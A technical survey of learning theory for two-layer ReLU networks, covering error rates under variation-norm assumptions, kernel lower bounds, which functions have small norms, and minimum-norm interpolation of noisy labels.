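*Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (Yang and Zhou, 2023) proves that wide two-layer networks with a limit on their scaled variation norm attain this rate, up to logarithmic factors, whenever α is below (d + 3)/2. The limit has to rise with the number of examples, almost as fast as √n when α = 1 and d = 100. Since the rate is minimax, no choice of network could improve on it. A network can avoid the curse of dimensionality only if the target has further structure, and a small variation norm is one kind that suffices.

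### From metric entropy to a rate

How quickly the error can fall depends on how many distinct functions a class contains. Metric entropy measures this at a chosen radius r. It is log N(r), where N(r) is the smallest number of balls needed to cover the class, and each ball contains the functions within root-mean-square distance r of its centre.

To see how entropy determines a rate, consider a method that looks only at the N(r) centres and picks the one with the lowest training error. One centre, g, lies within r of f*. Another centre h, at distance δ from g, starts with a disadvantage of roughly δ², and it can win only by fitting the noise. The help it gets from the noise is a random amount with standard deviation 2σδ/√n. The largest of N(r) such amounts is about √(2 log N(r)) standard deviations, so h can win only if

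δ² ≤ 2σδ √(2 log N(r) / n), or equivalently δ² ≤ 8σ² log N(r) / n.

The squared error is therefore of order r² + σ² log N(r)/n. A smaller radius reduces the first term but adds candidates and so increases the second. If log N(r) grows as r^(−p), the two terms balance when r^(2+p) is proportional to 1/n, and

squared error is of order n^(−2/(2+p)).

For functions with α derivatives, p = d/α, which gives the rate quoted above.

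Entropy also limits how accurate any method can be. The class contains roughly N(r) functions at least r apart, and the n noisy labels provide information of order nr²/σ² for distinguishing functions at about that distance. If log N(r) is larger than this, no method can reliably identify the right function, and an error of order r² is unavoidable. The threshold is again where r² equals σ² log N(r)/n. Parhi and Nowak rely on a general theorem by Yang and Barron that makes this argument precise.

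### Three rates for targets of limited norm

Take the functions with variation norm at most 1. If networks with m neurons can approximate each of them to within r, a cover of those networks also covers the class, with a slightly larger radius. The entropy is then of order md, roughly the number of weights, up to logarithms. Randomly sampled neurons achieve an error of order 1/√m, so m of order r^(−2) is enough. This gives p = 2 and the rate n^(−1/2), the same rate as the Rademacher argument gives.

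Carefully chosen neurons achieve a distance of order m^(−(d+3)/(2d)). Then p = 2d/(d + 3), and the rate improves to n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)). Parhi and Nowak proved in 2021 that fitting the data subject to ‖f‖_R ≤ C gives a squared error of order

C^(2d/(2d+3)) (σ²/n)^((d+3)/(2d+3)),

up to logarithms and a constant that depends on d. They also proved a lower bound with the same power of n over the same class, for inputs spread uniformly over the unit ball and Gaussian noise.

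In 2024 Liu and colleagues used a different argument for the l1 path norm. About d numbers describe a neuron of size 1, so roughly r^(−d) balls of radius r cover the set of single neurons. A theorem about weighted averages then bounds the entropy of all networks of norm at most 1, with exponent p = 2d/(d + 2), which gives the rate n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)). The theorem uses only the number of balls that cover the neurons, whereas the sharper estimate also uses the geometry of ReLU neurons.

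| Result | Exponent of 1/n | d = 1 | d = 6 | d = 100 | Matching lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E and colleagues; Wang and Lin (wide networks) | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | none for a fixed limit on the norm and fixed d |
| Liu and colleagues | (d+2)/(2d+2) | 0.750 (theorem needs d ≥ 5) | 0.571 | 0.505 | none |
| Parhi and Nowak; Yang and Zhou | (d+3)/(2d+3) | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.507 | yes, for a fixed limit on the norm |
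| Any method, one bounded derivative | 2/(d+2) | 0.667 | 0.250 | 0.020 | yes, for that class |

With six inputs, reducing the squared error to a tenth takes 100, 56 or 46 times as many examples under the first three rates. With 100 inputs it takes 100, 96 or 94 times as many, so the rates are nearly the same. If all constants are 1, a million examples then give errors of 0.00100, 0.00093 and 0.00090.

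The third exponent is also the minimax exponent for functions with (d + 3)/2 bounded derivatives. With 100 inputs, functions of limited variation norm are therefore as easy to learn as functions with 51.5 bounded derivatives, as measured by the exponent, even though some functions of limited variation norm have folds. The exponent stays above 1/2 because the condition on the target becomes more demanding as d increases.

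### The faster rate holds for wide networks too

Wang and Lin obtained the faster rate only for narrow networks. Their bound for wide networks falls as n^(−1/2). *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k neural networks* (Yang and Zhou, 2023) has the same rate for wide networks. Yang and Zhou's later paper refines the Rademacher argument and removes the difference between narrow and wide networks.

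The refinement is to measure complexity only near the target. Among networks of norm at most M, consider those whose root-mean-square size on the training inputs is at most δ. Yang and Zhou show that their Rademacher complexity is at most of order

δ^(3/(d+3)) M^(d/(d+3)) / √n,

up to logarithms, at every width. For δ = M, this is the familiar M/√n. Once we know that the trained network lies within δ of f*, only differences of size at most δ can still fit the noise, and they fit it less well than the whole class could. This gives a smaller bound on the error, which restricts the differences further. The process stops when δ² equals the complexity, which happens at

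δ² = M^(2d/(2d+3)) n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)).

The resulting guarantee holds for any width of at least order n^(d/(2d+3)), with no upper limit. If the constant is 1, this minimum is about 250 neurons for a million examples and six inputs. The guarantee assumes bounded labels and covers both a direct limit on the norm and weight decay with a properly chosen λ.

The newer guarantee reaches the rate of the first valley in Wang and Lin's bound at about the same width, and keeps it at all larger widths. So the rise between that bound's two valleys does not reflect a slower rate for wide networks, although a smaller rise could still exist within the constants and logarithmic factors.

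For the relu(z)^s networks that Li and colleagues analysed in 2026, the exponent becomes

(d + 2s + 1)/(2d + 2s + 1),

which agrees with the earlier one at s = 1. With six inputs it is 0.600, 0.647 and 0.684 for s = 1, 2 and 3. They prove a matching lower bound for targets whose Barron norm of order s is at most 1. The faster rates do not mean that squared or cubed units would learn a given target faster, because each s has its own class of targets. A single ReLU neuron with a fold among the inputs, for example, does not belong to the class for s = 2. Li and colleagues also show that if the target is known only to have a modest number of bounded derivatives, the same networks are back to the rate n^(−2α/(2α+d)), which no method can improve.

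### Why the n^(−1/2) lower bound needs an unlimited norm

Wang and Lin also prove a lower bound of n^(−1/2), up to logarithms, and conclude that wide networks are nearly minimax optimal. The bound is for the worst target among all functions with finite variation norm, however large the norm. They acknowledge that n^(−1/2) is not optimal when the norm has a fixed limit.

The two rates differ because only one assumes a fixed limit M on the target's norm. With that limit, the class of targets is the same for every n, and the error eventually falls at the faster rate. Without it, the worst target can become more complicated as n grows. In the formula with M^(2d/(2d+3)), a norm that grows as n^(3/(4d)) is enough to slow the bound to n^(−1/2). For a million examples, that norm is 5.6 with six inputs and only 1.1 with 100 inputs.

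But this lower bound cannot establish optimality, because the worst-case error over the unlimited class is infinite for every n. A smooth bump that is zero outside a small region, multiplied by any constant c, has a finite variation norm and so belongs to the class. There is some chance that none of the n random inputs falls in the region. The labels then do not depend on whether the target is zero or c times the bump, so any method must make a squared error of order c² on at least one of the two. Since c can be arbitrarily large, no rate is achievable. Wang and Lin's upper bound does not contradict this, because it assumes ‖f*‖ ≤ M and contains a factor of ‖f*‖².

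Wang and Lin's informal argument for n^(−1/2) has a related problem. A kernel's eigenvalues measure how much weight it gives to successively more complicated features. If the jth eigenvalue falls as j^(−γ), the minimax rate for functions of limited kernel norm is n^(−γ/(γ+1)). Wang and Lin let γ approach 1, which gives n^(−1/2). But a function with a small kernel norm for ReLU neurons also has a small variation norm, so the minimax rate cannot be slower than the one Parhi and Nowak proved. Therefore γ must be at least 1 + 3/d, and it can approach 1 only if d increases.

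### Dimension can hide in the constants and in the norm

A guarantee with an exponent near 1/2 can still suffer from the curse of dimensionality, because the constant in front may grow exponentially with the input dimension d. Parhi and Nowak, Wang and Lin, and Yang and Zhou all allow their constants to depend on d without stating how.

Suppose, as an invented example not taken from any theorem, that the faster rate came with a constant of 1.1^d, which is about 14,000 for 100 inputs. At that dimension the faster rate improves on n^(−1/2) by a factor of only n^(0.0074), so it would take about 10⁵⁶⁰ examples to make up for the constant. This illustrates why a slightly better exponent helps little by itself when d is large.

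Liu and colleagues address exactly this problem. They prove that for at least five inputs, the metric entropy of networks with l1 path norm at most 1 is no more than

C d r^(−2d/(d+2)),

where C does not depend on d. To get this, they went through the proof of the theorem about weighted averages and tracked its constants. They accept a slightly slower rate than the minimax one, and in exchange they can rule out a hidden exponential factor, since their final error bound grows at most linearly with d.

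The gain is theoretical, because the constant C in their proof is 10⁷. They also derive a simpler bound on the entropy, about 70 ln(d) r^(−2), directly from the complexity of the class. The new bound is smaller than the simpler one only when r is below about 4 × 10⁻¹² for six inputs, or about 10⁻¹⁶⁵ for 100 inputs. At any realistic sample size, the simpler bound is therefore better, despite its slower rate. The true constant may be much smaller than 10⁷, but none of these papers proves this. In 2026, Li and colleagues warned that the constants in one of their approximation theorems may suffer from the curse of dimensionality, and they left open whether a better proof could avoid it.

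The n^(−1/2) bound of E and colleagues is much safer in this respect. Its dependence on the number of inputs, d, is an explicit factor of √(ln(2d)), which grows by only 59% when d goes from 10 to 1,000. The corresponding bound for the scaled variation norm does not contain d if every input vector has length at most 1.

Both statements hold the norm fixed, but the norm can also depend on the dimension. The bounds are roughly proportional to ‖f*‖ when d is large. If the norm of a family of targets doubled with each additional input dimension, the number of examples needed would grow exponentially, even if d did not appear explicitly in the bound. Therefore, even if a guarantee avoids the curse of dimensionality for functions of norm 1, we can't apply it to a particular task without knowing how large the norm of its target is.

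All these rates apply to a global minimum, which Liu and colleagues note can be NP-hard to find, so the difficulty may also move from the number of examples needed to the amount of computation.

### Why kernel methods do worse

Kernel methods and random-feature models fix their neurons before seeing the labels and learn only the output weights.

In 2018, E and colleagues compared the norms used to bound the error of kernel methods and two-layer networks. Kernel ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on the kernel norm. For a target with a finite kernel norm, the method's error falls as that norm divided by √n, the same power of n as in their bound for networks. However, the kernel norm is never smaller than the Barron norm and can be much larger.

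A target that consists of a single neuron of size 1 is the extreme case. Its variation norm is at most 1, and equals 1 in the example that E and colleagues give. Its norm in the kernel space of uniformly distributed neurons is infinite. To see why, suppose we try to imitate the neuron by spreading its output weight evenly over all neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction. If these neurons make up a fraction q of the distribution, each needs an output weight of 1/q. The average absolute output weight over the whole distribution is q × 1/q = 1, whatever q is. But the kernel norm is the root mean square, which is

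√(q × 1/q²) = 1/√q.

A closer imitation needs a narrower range of directions, so as the imitation improves, q tends to zero and the kernel norm grows without limit. The norm grows faster when there are more inputs, because the fraction of directions within a small angle θ of a given direction is roughly proportional to θ^d. Halving θ multiplies the kernel norm by about 2^(d/2), which is 8 for six inputs and about 10¹⁵ for 100.

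E and colleagues tested this by training both methods on a single-neuron target and estimating β, where the error falls as n^(−β) with the number of examples n. The last two columns convert these exponents into the factor by which n must grow to reduce the error to a tenth.

| Inputs | β, network | β, kernel | Factor, network | Factor, kernel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.50 | 7 | 100 |
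| 100 | 1.23 | 0.35 | 6.5 | 720 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 0.14 | 9.6 | 14 million |

The network's exponent hardly changes with dimension, while the kernel's falls by more than two thirds. The network's exponent is also much larger than the 1/2 in the theorem, which has to hold for every target in the Barron space. This target is the easiest possible one for a network, because it has only d unknown weights and the error of a model with a fixed number of parameters typically falls as 1/n. The experiment therefore illustrates the difference between the norms well, but it is a poor guide to how large the network's advantage would be on other targets. E and colleagues don't report the sample sizes or network widths they used.

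### Lower bounds for fixed features

The infinite norm makes the usual guarantee for kernels useless, but it does not prove that kernels must do badly. Proving that requires a lower bound, and a counting argument gives a simple one.

The prediction of a kernel method is a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training input, and the labels affect only the weights. Suppose the class of targets contains 2n functions that are uncorrelated with one another and have mean square s². The weighted sums form a space of at most n dimensions, which can account for at most half of the total squared size of the 2n targets. The method therefore has a squared error of at least s²/2 on some target, even without noise.

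Waves provide the uncorrelated functions. The number of different waves with frequency up to F grows as F^d, so we can find 2n of them with F of order n^(1/d). Multiplying each wave by something of order 1/F² keeps its variation norm below 1 and gives it a mean square of order 1/F⁴, which is n^(−4/d) up to factors that depend on d. With 100 inputs, this is n^(−0.04). A two-layer network avoids this limit because its neurons are fitted to the labels, so it needs only the few that suit the target.

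Parhi and Nowak prove a sharper lower bound of order

n^(−3/(d+3)),

using ridgelets, which are localised waves that vary in a single direction. It applies to every method whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, however they depend on the inputs, and so to kernel ridge regression with a fixed penalty. The exponent is 0.75 with one input, 0.33 with six and 0.03 with 100. Reducing the squared error to a tenth then takes at least 1,000 times as many examples with six inputs, against 46 for the network. With 100 inputs it takes about 2 × 10³⁴ times as many, against 94. The kernels in the experiment of E and colleagues did better than this, which is no contradiction because the lower bound concerns the worst target of limited norm.

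Wang and Lin give a lower bound for random-feature models with m features, even when the ridge penalty suits the target perfectly:

squared error ≥ C M / (d min(m, n)^(1/d)).

More examples do not reduce this bound once n exceeds m, and more features do not reduce it once m exceeds n. However, the formula cannot be right as written. A very large penalty makes the model predict zero, and the squared error is then at most M² for a target that is zero at the origin. For small M, this is less than the lower bound. The most likely explanation is a missing square, which would change the exponent from 1/d to 2/d. Both exponents shrink towards zero as d grows, so the conclusion that random features suffer from the curse of dimensionality would still hold.

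Linear methods are at a disadvantage even with one input, where the minimax rate is n^(−4/5) and the best linear method achieves n^(−3/4). To illustrate the difference, Parhi and Nowak took a function that oscillates rapidly in one region and slowly in another, and fitted it with a cubic smoothing spline, a kernel method with a single penalty for the whole curve. A large penalty flattened the rapid oscillations and a small one fitted noise in the quiet region, while a ReLU network with weight decay could place many folds in one region and few in the other. With two inputs, both kinds of method recovered a sum of three smooth bumps, but the kernel method struggled with a triangular wave running in one direction. They tuned the penalties by hand and compared the results by eye. They also point out that some classical nonlinear methods, such as wavelet shrinkage, achieve n^(−4/5) with one input,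 so in that case the advantage belongs to adaptive methods in general, not just to neural networks.

Liu and colleagues found no such advantage in a small test with three inputs. They trained a network to the global minimum of a loss with a path-norm penalty, using between 10 and 1,000 noiseless examples of a single neuron's output. As examples were added, the network improved at the same rate as a kernel method. They attribute this to the low dimension, and their theorem applies only to five or more inputs. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs and 569 cases, the network had a clearly lower test error than the kernel method, whose error barely fell as the training set grew. The solver was slow and unstable, and they do not claim that it beats ordinary gradient descent.

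## Which target functions have a small norm?

With many inputs, the bounds on a network's error are roughly proportional to the norm of its target, so they are useful only if that norm is moderate. Unless stated otherwise, the norms below use the Euclidean length of the input weights and leave offsets and added constants free.

### Functions of a few neurons or a few directions

A sum of ten neurons of size 1 has a norm of at most 10, whether there are five inputs or five thousand.

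The norm also need not grow with the number of inputs, d, when a function varies in only a few directions. Suppose f(x) = g(u_1·x, …, u_k·x), where the vectors u_j are perpendicular and have length 1. Any network for g becomes a network for f if we feed it these k projections. A neuron with weight vector (c_1, …, c_k) in the network for g then has weight vector c_1u_1 + … + c_ku_k on the original inputs. The two vectors have the same length, so the norm of f is at most the norm of g. Under the l1 convention, the norm of f can be up to √d times larger if the directions mix many inputs.

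Some complicated functions need only one direction. Let each of the d inputs be +1 or −1, and let the label be their product, called the parity. Flipping any input flips the label, but the label depends only on the sum of the inputs, alternating as that sum rises from −d to d in steps of 2. A zigzag along the direction (1, …, 1) with about d folds therefore fits the labels of all 2^d possible inputs. For d = 100, its total size, including the offsets, is about 10,000.

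At least one other labelling of the same inputs needs a far larger norm. By the earlier limit on memorising noise, matching every pattern of signs requires allowing a norm of at least √n/(2R), which is about 5.6 × 10¹³ for n = 2¹⁰⁰ and R = √101.

### Smooth functions

A sufficiently smooth function has a finite norm, but the smoothness required rises with d. The Fourier bound is finite if the integral of ‖ω‖² |f̂(ω)| is finite, where f̂(ω) is the amplitude of the wave with frequency ω. If f has s square-integrable derivatives, the integral of ‖ω‖^(2s) |f̂(ω)|² is finite. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the first integral is then also finite if ‖ω‖^(4−2s) has a finite integral over high frequencies. The volume of frequencies near length F grows as F^(d−1), so this condition requires s > d/2 + 2.

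*Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020) gives a sufficient condition for bounded regions with smooth boundaries: the function must have more than d/2 + 2 square-integrable derivatives. Li and colleagues quote a slightly weaker requirement of (d + 3)/2 square-integrable derivatives on the unit ball. Ongie and colleagues prove that d + 1 integrable derivatives are enough on the whole space when d is odd. With 101 inputs, the first condition requires more than 52.5 derivatives, the second requires 52 and the third requires 102.

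A function can have a finite norm without meeting any of these conditions, as a single neuron does. Meeting them also doesn't ensure that the norm is small. DeVore and colleagues consider classical smoothness an unrealistic assumption when the number of inputs, d, is large. Smoothness is more plausible for a function that varies in only three directions, where three square-integrable derivatives in those directions are enough for a finite norm, however large d is.

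For some functions, the smoothness needed for a finite norm does grow with the dimension d. One example is the bump that equals (1 − ‖x‖²)^k inside the unit ball and zero outside. For odd d of at least 3, Ongie and colleagues prove that its norm on the whole of space is finite exactly when k ≥ (d + 1)/2. With k = 2, the norm is about 46 for three inputs and infinite for five. The norm becomes infinite because of the edge of the ball, where the bump joins the zero function. Inside the ball the function is a polynomial, and its norm there is finite for every d. If k = (d + 5)/2, the norm on the whole of space lies between d(d + 5) and 2d(d + 5). Shrinking the bump's radius to ε while keeping its height multiplies the norm by 1/ε, as with the triangular bump in one dimension.

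### The length of a vector and its square

The average of relu(u·x) over all directions u is proportional to ‖x‖, because no direction is special. The factor is close to 1/√(2πd), so

‖x‖ ≈ √(2πd) × average of relu(u·x).

The norm of ‖x‖ is therefore about 2.5√d, or 25 for 100 inputs. E and Wojtowytsch use this representation, and the uniqueness theorem of Ongie and colleagues for even measures implies that no other representation gives a smaller value. E and Wojtowytsch also show that 1/√(‖x‖² + 1), a smooth hill with long tails, has a norm of at most a constant times √d over the whole space.

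The sum of squared coordinates, ‖x‖², has a larger norm. On the interval from −1 to 1, the slope of x_i² rises from −2 to 2, so its norm is 4 and the sum has a norm of at most 4d. Building the function along any other perpendicular axes, or spreading its folds evenly over all directions, gives the same bound. On the unit ball no representation gives a smaller one, because averaging a representation over all rotations leaves ‖x‖² unchanged and cannot increase the bound, and only one evenly spread arrangement of folds produces this function.

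A function very close to ‖x‖² has a much smaller norm. For a random direction u, the product u·x is usually no larger than about 1/√d, so folds far from the origin hardly matter in the evenly spread version. Keeping only the folds within 3/√d of the origin cuts the norm to 12√d and changes the function by less than 0.0005 anywhere in the ball. The norm falls from 400 to 120 with 100 inputs, and from 40,000 to 1,200 with 10,000 inputs.

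On the cube, where each input ranges from −1 to 1, the l1 version of the norm of the sum of squares lies between 2d and 6d. In *Learning the mapping x ↦ ∑_{i=1}^d x_i^2*, Zhang, Zepeda-Núñez and colleagues (2020) calculate how many examples are needed to learn this sum. They divide it by d, which keeps the norm below a constant, but a squared error of ε in the original sum then corresponds to ε/d² in the scaled one. The theorem for penalised training bounds the scaled error by a constant times √(ln(d)/n), so its guarantee requires about d⁴/ε² examples, and doubling the number of inputs multiplies this by 16. If we want to explain only a fixed fraction of the sum's variance, about d² examples are enough, because that variance grows with d.

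They also trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on 4 to 60 inputs. Without a penalty, the number of examples needed grew roughly as d^4.5. With a penalty on the weights or the path norm, it grew more slowly than the theory predicts (they report d² in one place and d^2.5 in another). A network that applied one small subnetwork to every input and summed the results did far better than either, with almost no generalisation gap. The target is simple in a way that the variation norm does not capture.

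### Kinks that curve or stop

Consider the distance from x to the unit circle, with two inputs. This function has a kink at every point of the circle, and E and Wojtowytsch show that its norm is infinite. Their starting point is a formula for the jump in slope at a point p in a direction v:

jump = sum of a |v·w| over the neurons whose folds pass through p,

where w is a neuron's input weight vector, and the sum becomes an integral for an infinitely wide network. A kink at p therefore needs a positive total size of neurons with folds through p. A straight fold meets the circle at most twice, so the neurons that bend the function at one point contribute to hardly any others. There are uncountably many points on the circle, and no finite total can supply them all.

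E and Wojtowytsch prove that the kinks of a function with finite norm lie within a countable collection of flat pieces, such as points, lines and planes. The length ‖x‖ satisfies this condition because its only kink is at the origin.

A straight kink that stops partway across the domain also makes the norm infinite. The product relu(x_1) relu(x_2) has kinks along the positive halves of the two axes but none along the negative halves. A neuron's kink runs all the way across the domain, so this product has infinite norm even on the square [−1, 1]². Two functions of finite norm can therefore have a product of infinite norm. The maximum of three or more inputs, max(x_1, …, x_d), also has infinite norm on the cube. The maximum of two inputs has finite norm because it equals x_1 + relu(x_2 − x_1).

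### A pyramid that needs three layers

Ongie and colleagues use a pyramid to show what an extra layer can do. With two inputs, it is

f(x) = relu(1 − |x_1| − |x_2|).

A three-layer network computes the pyramid exactly with five neurons. Four in the first hidden layer compute relu(x_1), relu(−x_1), relu(x_2) and relu(−x_2), and one in the second subtracts their sum from 1 and applies the ReLU. All the weights are 1 or −1. The pyramid's two-layer norm over the whole plane is infinite, because its ridges run along the axes but stop at the corners of the base, and no collection of folds along complete lines can reproduce this with finite total size.

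In 2019, Ongie and colleagues knew of no earlier result that separated networks of different depths by norm. Previous results counted neurons, so a two-layer network could make up for its missing layer by being wider. Extra width does not help here, because E and colleagues prove that if networks of path norm at most Q converge to a continuous function at every input, that function has Barron norm at most Q. Two-layer networks that approximate the pyramid ever more closely must therefore have path norms that grow without limit. Ongie and colleagues leave open how fast the norm must grow as the permitted error shrinks, so the example does not show that a rough approximation needs a large norm.

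### The region changes the answer

The pyramid is cheap if all the inputs lie inside its base. There it equals 1 − |x_1| − |x_2|, which needs four neurons of size 1. Other functions also change status with the region:

| Function | Norm on a bounded region | Norm on the whole of space |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cos(x), one input | finite on any interval | infinite |
| ‖x‖ | about 2.5√d on the unit ball | about 2.5√d |
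| ‖x‖² | 4d on the unit ball | infinite |
| Distance to the unit sphere, two or more inputs | about 2.5√d on the unit ball, infinite on a larger ball | infinite |
| Bump with k = 2, five inputs | finite on the unit ball | infinite |
| Pyramid, two inputs | at most 4 inside its base | infinite |

The cosine has an infinite norm on the whole line because its slope keeps oscillating by the same amount forever. Practical inputs are bounded, so the middle column is usually the relevant one.

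Checking a region piece by piece is not enough, however, because a function can have a finite norm near every point and an infinite norm over the whole region. E and Wojtowytsch give an example on the plane with the half-line x_1 = 0, x_2 ≥ 0 removed. Their function equals relu(x_2) where x_1 > 0 and zero elsewhere. It has a kink along the positive x_1-axis, which would have to continue along the negative x_1-axis for the norm to be finite.

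### Do real tasks have small-norm targets?

DeVore and colleagues point out that researchers do not agree on which functions occur in applications. We also cannot tell from a finite dataset whether a target's norm is finite, because adding a tiny curved kink between the examples would make the norm infinite without changing any label.

Data can rule out a small norm. E and Wojtowytsch show that a function's slope never exceeds its norm, so if two inputs are 0.05 apart and their expected labels differ by 1, the target's norm is at least 20. When the labels contain no noise, the smallest norm of any function that fits them all is a stronger lower bound. We would have evidence against a small-norm target if this bound kept rising as we added examples, and evidence for one if it levelled off.

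A trained network could provide evidence in the other direction. If a network of norm 50 predicts new examples almost as well as possible, it computes a function of norm at most 50 that is close to the target on typical inputs. This is nearly enough for the theory, because the proof for penalised training works with any comparison network of the same width. The target can therefore have an infinite norm, as long as such a network with moderate norm approximates it well.

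Error that falls quickly as the sample grows is weaker evidence of a small variation norm. It suggests that the target has more structure than a few bounded derivatives, but that structure could be of another kind. DeVore and colleagues note that smoothness is a more useful assumption if the inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface, as the images in a dataset might.

### Does the assumption only move the puzzle?

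One objection is that the theory explains why large networks generalise by assuming that the target function has a small norm. It doesn't explain why the labels of photographs or patients should follow such a function.

Every learning guarantee has to assume something about the target. Suppose we label each of 2¹⁰⁰ inputs by tossing a coin, then train on a million of them. The training labels carry no information about the other labels, so every method gets half of the remaining inputs wrong on average. A guarantee for all targets would have to cover these random labellings too. Even a bound on the target's derivatives can be too weak an assumption when there are many input variables, because of the curse of dimensionality.

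This reply shows that some assumption is necessary, but it gives no reason to prefer this one. The theory still explains something that the objection leaves out. Even when the target has a small norm, a wide network can fit the sample with a function of very large norm, and the guarantee shows that a penalty prevents this at any width. This explains why spare parameters need not harm generalisation, but leaves open whether real data come from small-norm targets.

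Li and colleagues make a stronger case for the assumption by describing the Barron space as the largest class that two-layer ReLU networks can learn efficiently. The converse theorem of E and colleagues supports this description only for networks whose path norms stay bounded. The weighted norms of DeVore and colleagues define strictly larger classes, which two-layer networks approximate at the same rate. Nobody has yet characterised all the functions that two-layer networks with two or more inputs approximate at a given rate.

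## What happens when the network fits noisy labels exactly?

A penalty can keep a network from fitting noise, but many networks fit every label exactly by the end of training. Infinitely many functions fit the labels exactly, and norm-based theories usually study the one with the smallest norm, the minimum-norm interpolant. Global minimisers with weight decay approach it as the penalty constant shrinks to zero. This does not show that training without a penalty also finds it.

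### Labels without noise

The target f* fits noiseless labels exactly, so the minimum-norm interpolant has a norm of at most ‖f*‖, however many examples there are. Its training error is zero, so the bound on the generalisation gap also limits its test error. E, Ma and Wu (2021), in *The Generalization Error of the Minimum-norm Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, prove that for the l1 path norm the expected squared distance from f* is at most of order

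(‖f*‖² + 1) √(ln(2d)/n).

A network of finite width usually cannot compute f*, so the interpolant has two parts. The first part approximates f* with sampled neurons and has a path norm of at most 2‖f*‖. The second part uses many random neurons to correct the small errors that remain at the training inputs, which adds at most ‖f*‖. The smallest path norm of an interpolating network is therefore at most 3‖f*‖.

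The proof needs at least 8n² ln(2n²) neurons, about 116 million for 1,000 examples, and more if some inputs lie close together. Far fewer are enough. The same reasoning as in the earlier pruning argument shows that some minimum-norm interpolant has at most n neurons, so the smallest norm at any width of n or more is at most ‖f*‖, without the factor of 3.

The error also depends on where the training inputs lie. Li, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces*, measure this by h, the greatest distance from any point of the unit ball to the nearest training input. They use a weighted norm that penalises neurons less if they switch on only near the edge of the ball. For ReLU networks, the root-mean-square distance between the minimum-norm interpolant and f* is at most a constant times h^(3/4) ‖f*‖. The same rate holds for any interpolant whose norm is at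 most a fixed multiple of ‖f*‖, so training does not have to find the one with the smallest norm.

Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for training inputs that all lie at least a fixed fraction of h from the edge. The worst target is a neuron that is active only in a thin cap at the edge, where there are no training inputs. All its labels are zero, so the minimum-norm interpolant is the zero function and its error is the entire neuron.

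If the n training inputs are evenly spread, h is of order n^(−1/d), and the bound on the squared error falls as n^(−3/(2d)). When d = 6, this rate is n^(−1/4), which is slower than the n^(−1/2) rate of E and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the slower bound holds for every placement of the training inputs, and its weighted norm admits more target functions.

### The norm needed to fit noise

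When the labels are noisy, f* no longer fits the data, so its norm no longer bounds the norm of the interpolant. The earlier zigzag shows how large the interpolant's norm can become. It fits n inputs spaced 1/n apart, with labels that alternate between +1 and −1, and these labels are pure noise if the target is zero.

The slope changes by 4n at each of the n − 2 inner points, which gives

smallest norm = 4n(n − 2).

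Savarese and colleagues prove that, for any labels, joining the points with straight lines gives the smallest norm of any function that fits them when the offsets are free. For 100 points the norm is 39,200, compared with 8 for a triangular bump of height 1 and half-width ½.

The norm bound is useless here. For a loss that lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction, the bound on the generalisation gap is more than 22,000. More data makes the bound worse, because the norm grows as n² but is divided only by √n. With 10,000 points, the bound is about 23 million.

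The actual error is modest. The zigzag moves back and forth between −1 and 1, so its mean squared distance from the target is 1/3. It is possible to do even better with a much larger norm, by placing a very narrow triangular spike at each training input and leaving the function at zero everywhere else:

| Function, for 100 points | Fits every label? | Norm | Mean squared distance from the target |
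| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | no | 0 | 0 |
| Zigzag (minimum-norm interpolant) | yes | 39,200 | 0.33 |
| Spikes of half-width 0.0001 | yes | 4,000,000 | 0.007 |

Of the two interpolants in the table, the one with a norm about 100 times larger has an error about 50 times smaller. Functions with a small norm tend to bend gradually, but a function that has to pass through a noisy label has a smaller error if it returns to the target abruptly.

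Among labels of ±1, alternating ones require the largest norm, but fitting other noise also takes a large norm. If each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the smallest norm that fits all n points exactly averages 2n(n − 2), or 19,600 for 100 points. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1, the average for 100 points is about 1,900.

The required norm grows more slowly when there are more inputs. The complexity bound of Yang and Zhou, which underlies the faster rate for wide networks, implies that matching every pattern of ±1 labels takes a norm of at least order

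n^((d+3)/(2d)),

up to logarithms and constants that may depend on d. The exponent is 2 for one input, as in the zigzag, and 0.75 for six inputs. It approaches ½ as d increases.

A norm of order √n is still too large for the generalisation bound to be useful, because the bound is proportional to the norm divided by √n and so does not shrink as examples are added. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, prove that for some ±1 labels, even reducing the training error to half the labels' mean square needs a scaled variation norm of at least √n/8. They also construct networks that come close to this minimum when the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, fitting arbitrary bounded labels with a small error and a norm of order √n up to logarithmic factors. They point out that the generalisation bound has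 to be vacuous for random labels.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

The bound does not determine how much harm interpolation does, so theorists study the interpolant directly. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* classified overfitting by what happens to the test error as the number of examples grows. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the best possible value. It is tempered if the error settles at a higher but still useful level, which usually depends on the amount of noise. It is catastrophic if the error grows without limit in regression, or if the predictions become no better than guessing in classification.

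*Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) works out which of these occurs for minimum-norm regression with one input variable, drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. The norm includes the offsets but not a skip connection. The error is the expected value of |f(x) − y|^p, so p = 1 gives the absolute loss and p = 2 the squared loss. The noise level is the error of f*, which equals the expected value of |noise|^p.

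| Loss | Random inputs, with probability approaching 1 | Random inputs, averaged over training sets | Evenly spaced inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 1 (absolute) | at most a constant times the noise level | infinite | at most a constant times the noise level |
| p between 1 and 2 | at most C/(2 − p) times the noise level | infinite | at most a constant times the noise level |
| p = 2 (squared) and above | grows without limit | infinite | at most a constant times the noise level |

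The upper bounds hold for any target with a bounded slope and any distribution of noise. When the target is zero and the noise is Gaussian, Joshi and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, c/(2 − p) times the noise level, for p below 2, and they prove the divergence for p ≥ 2.

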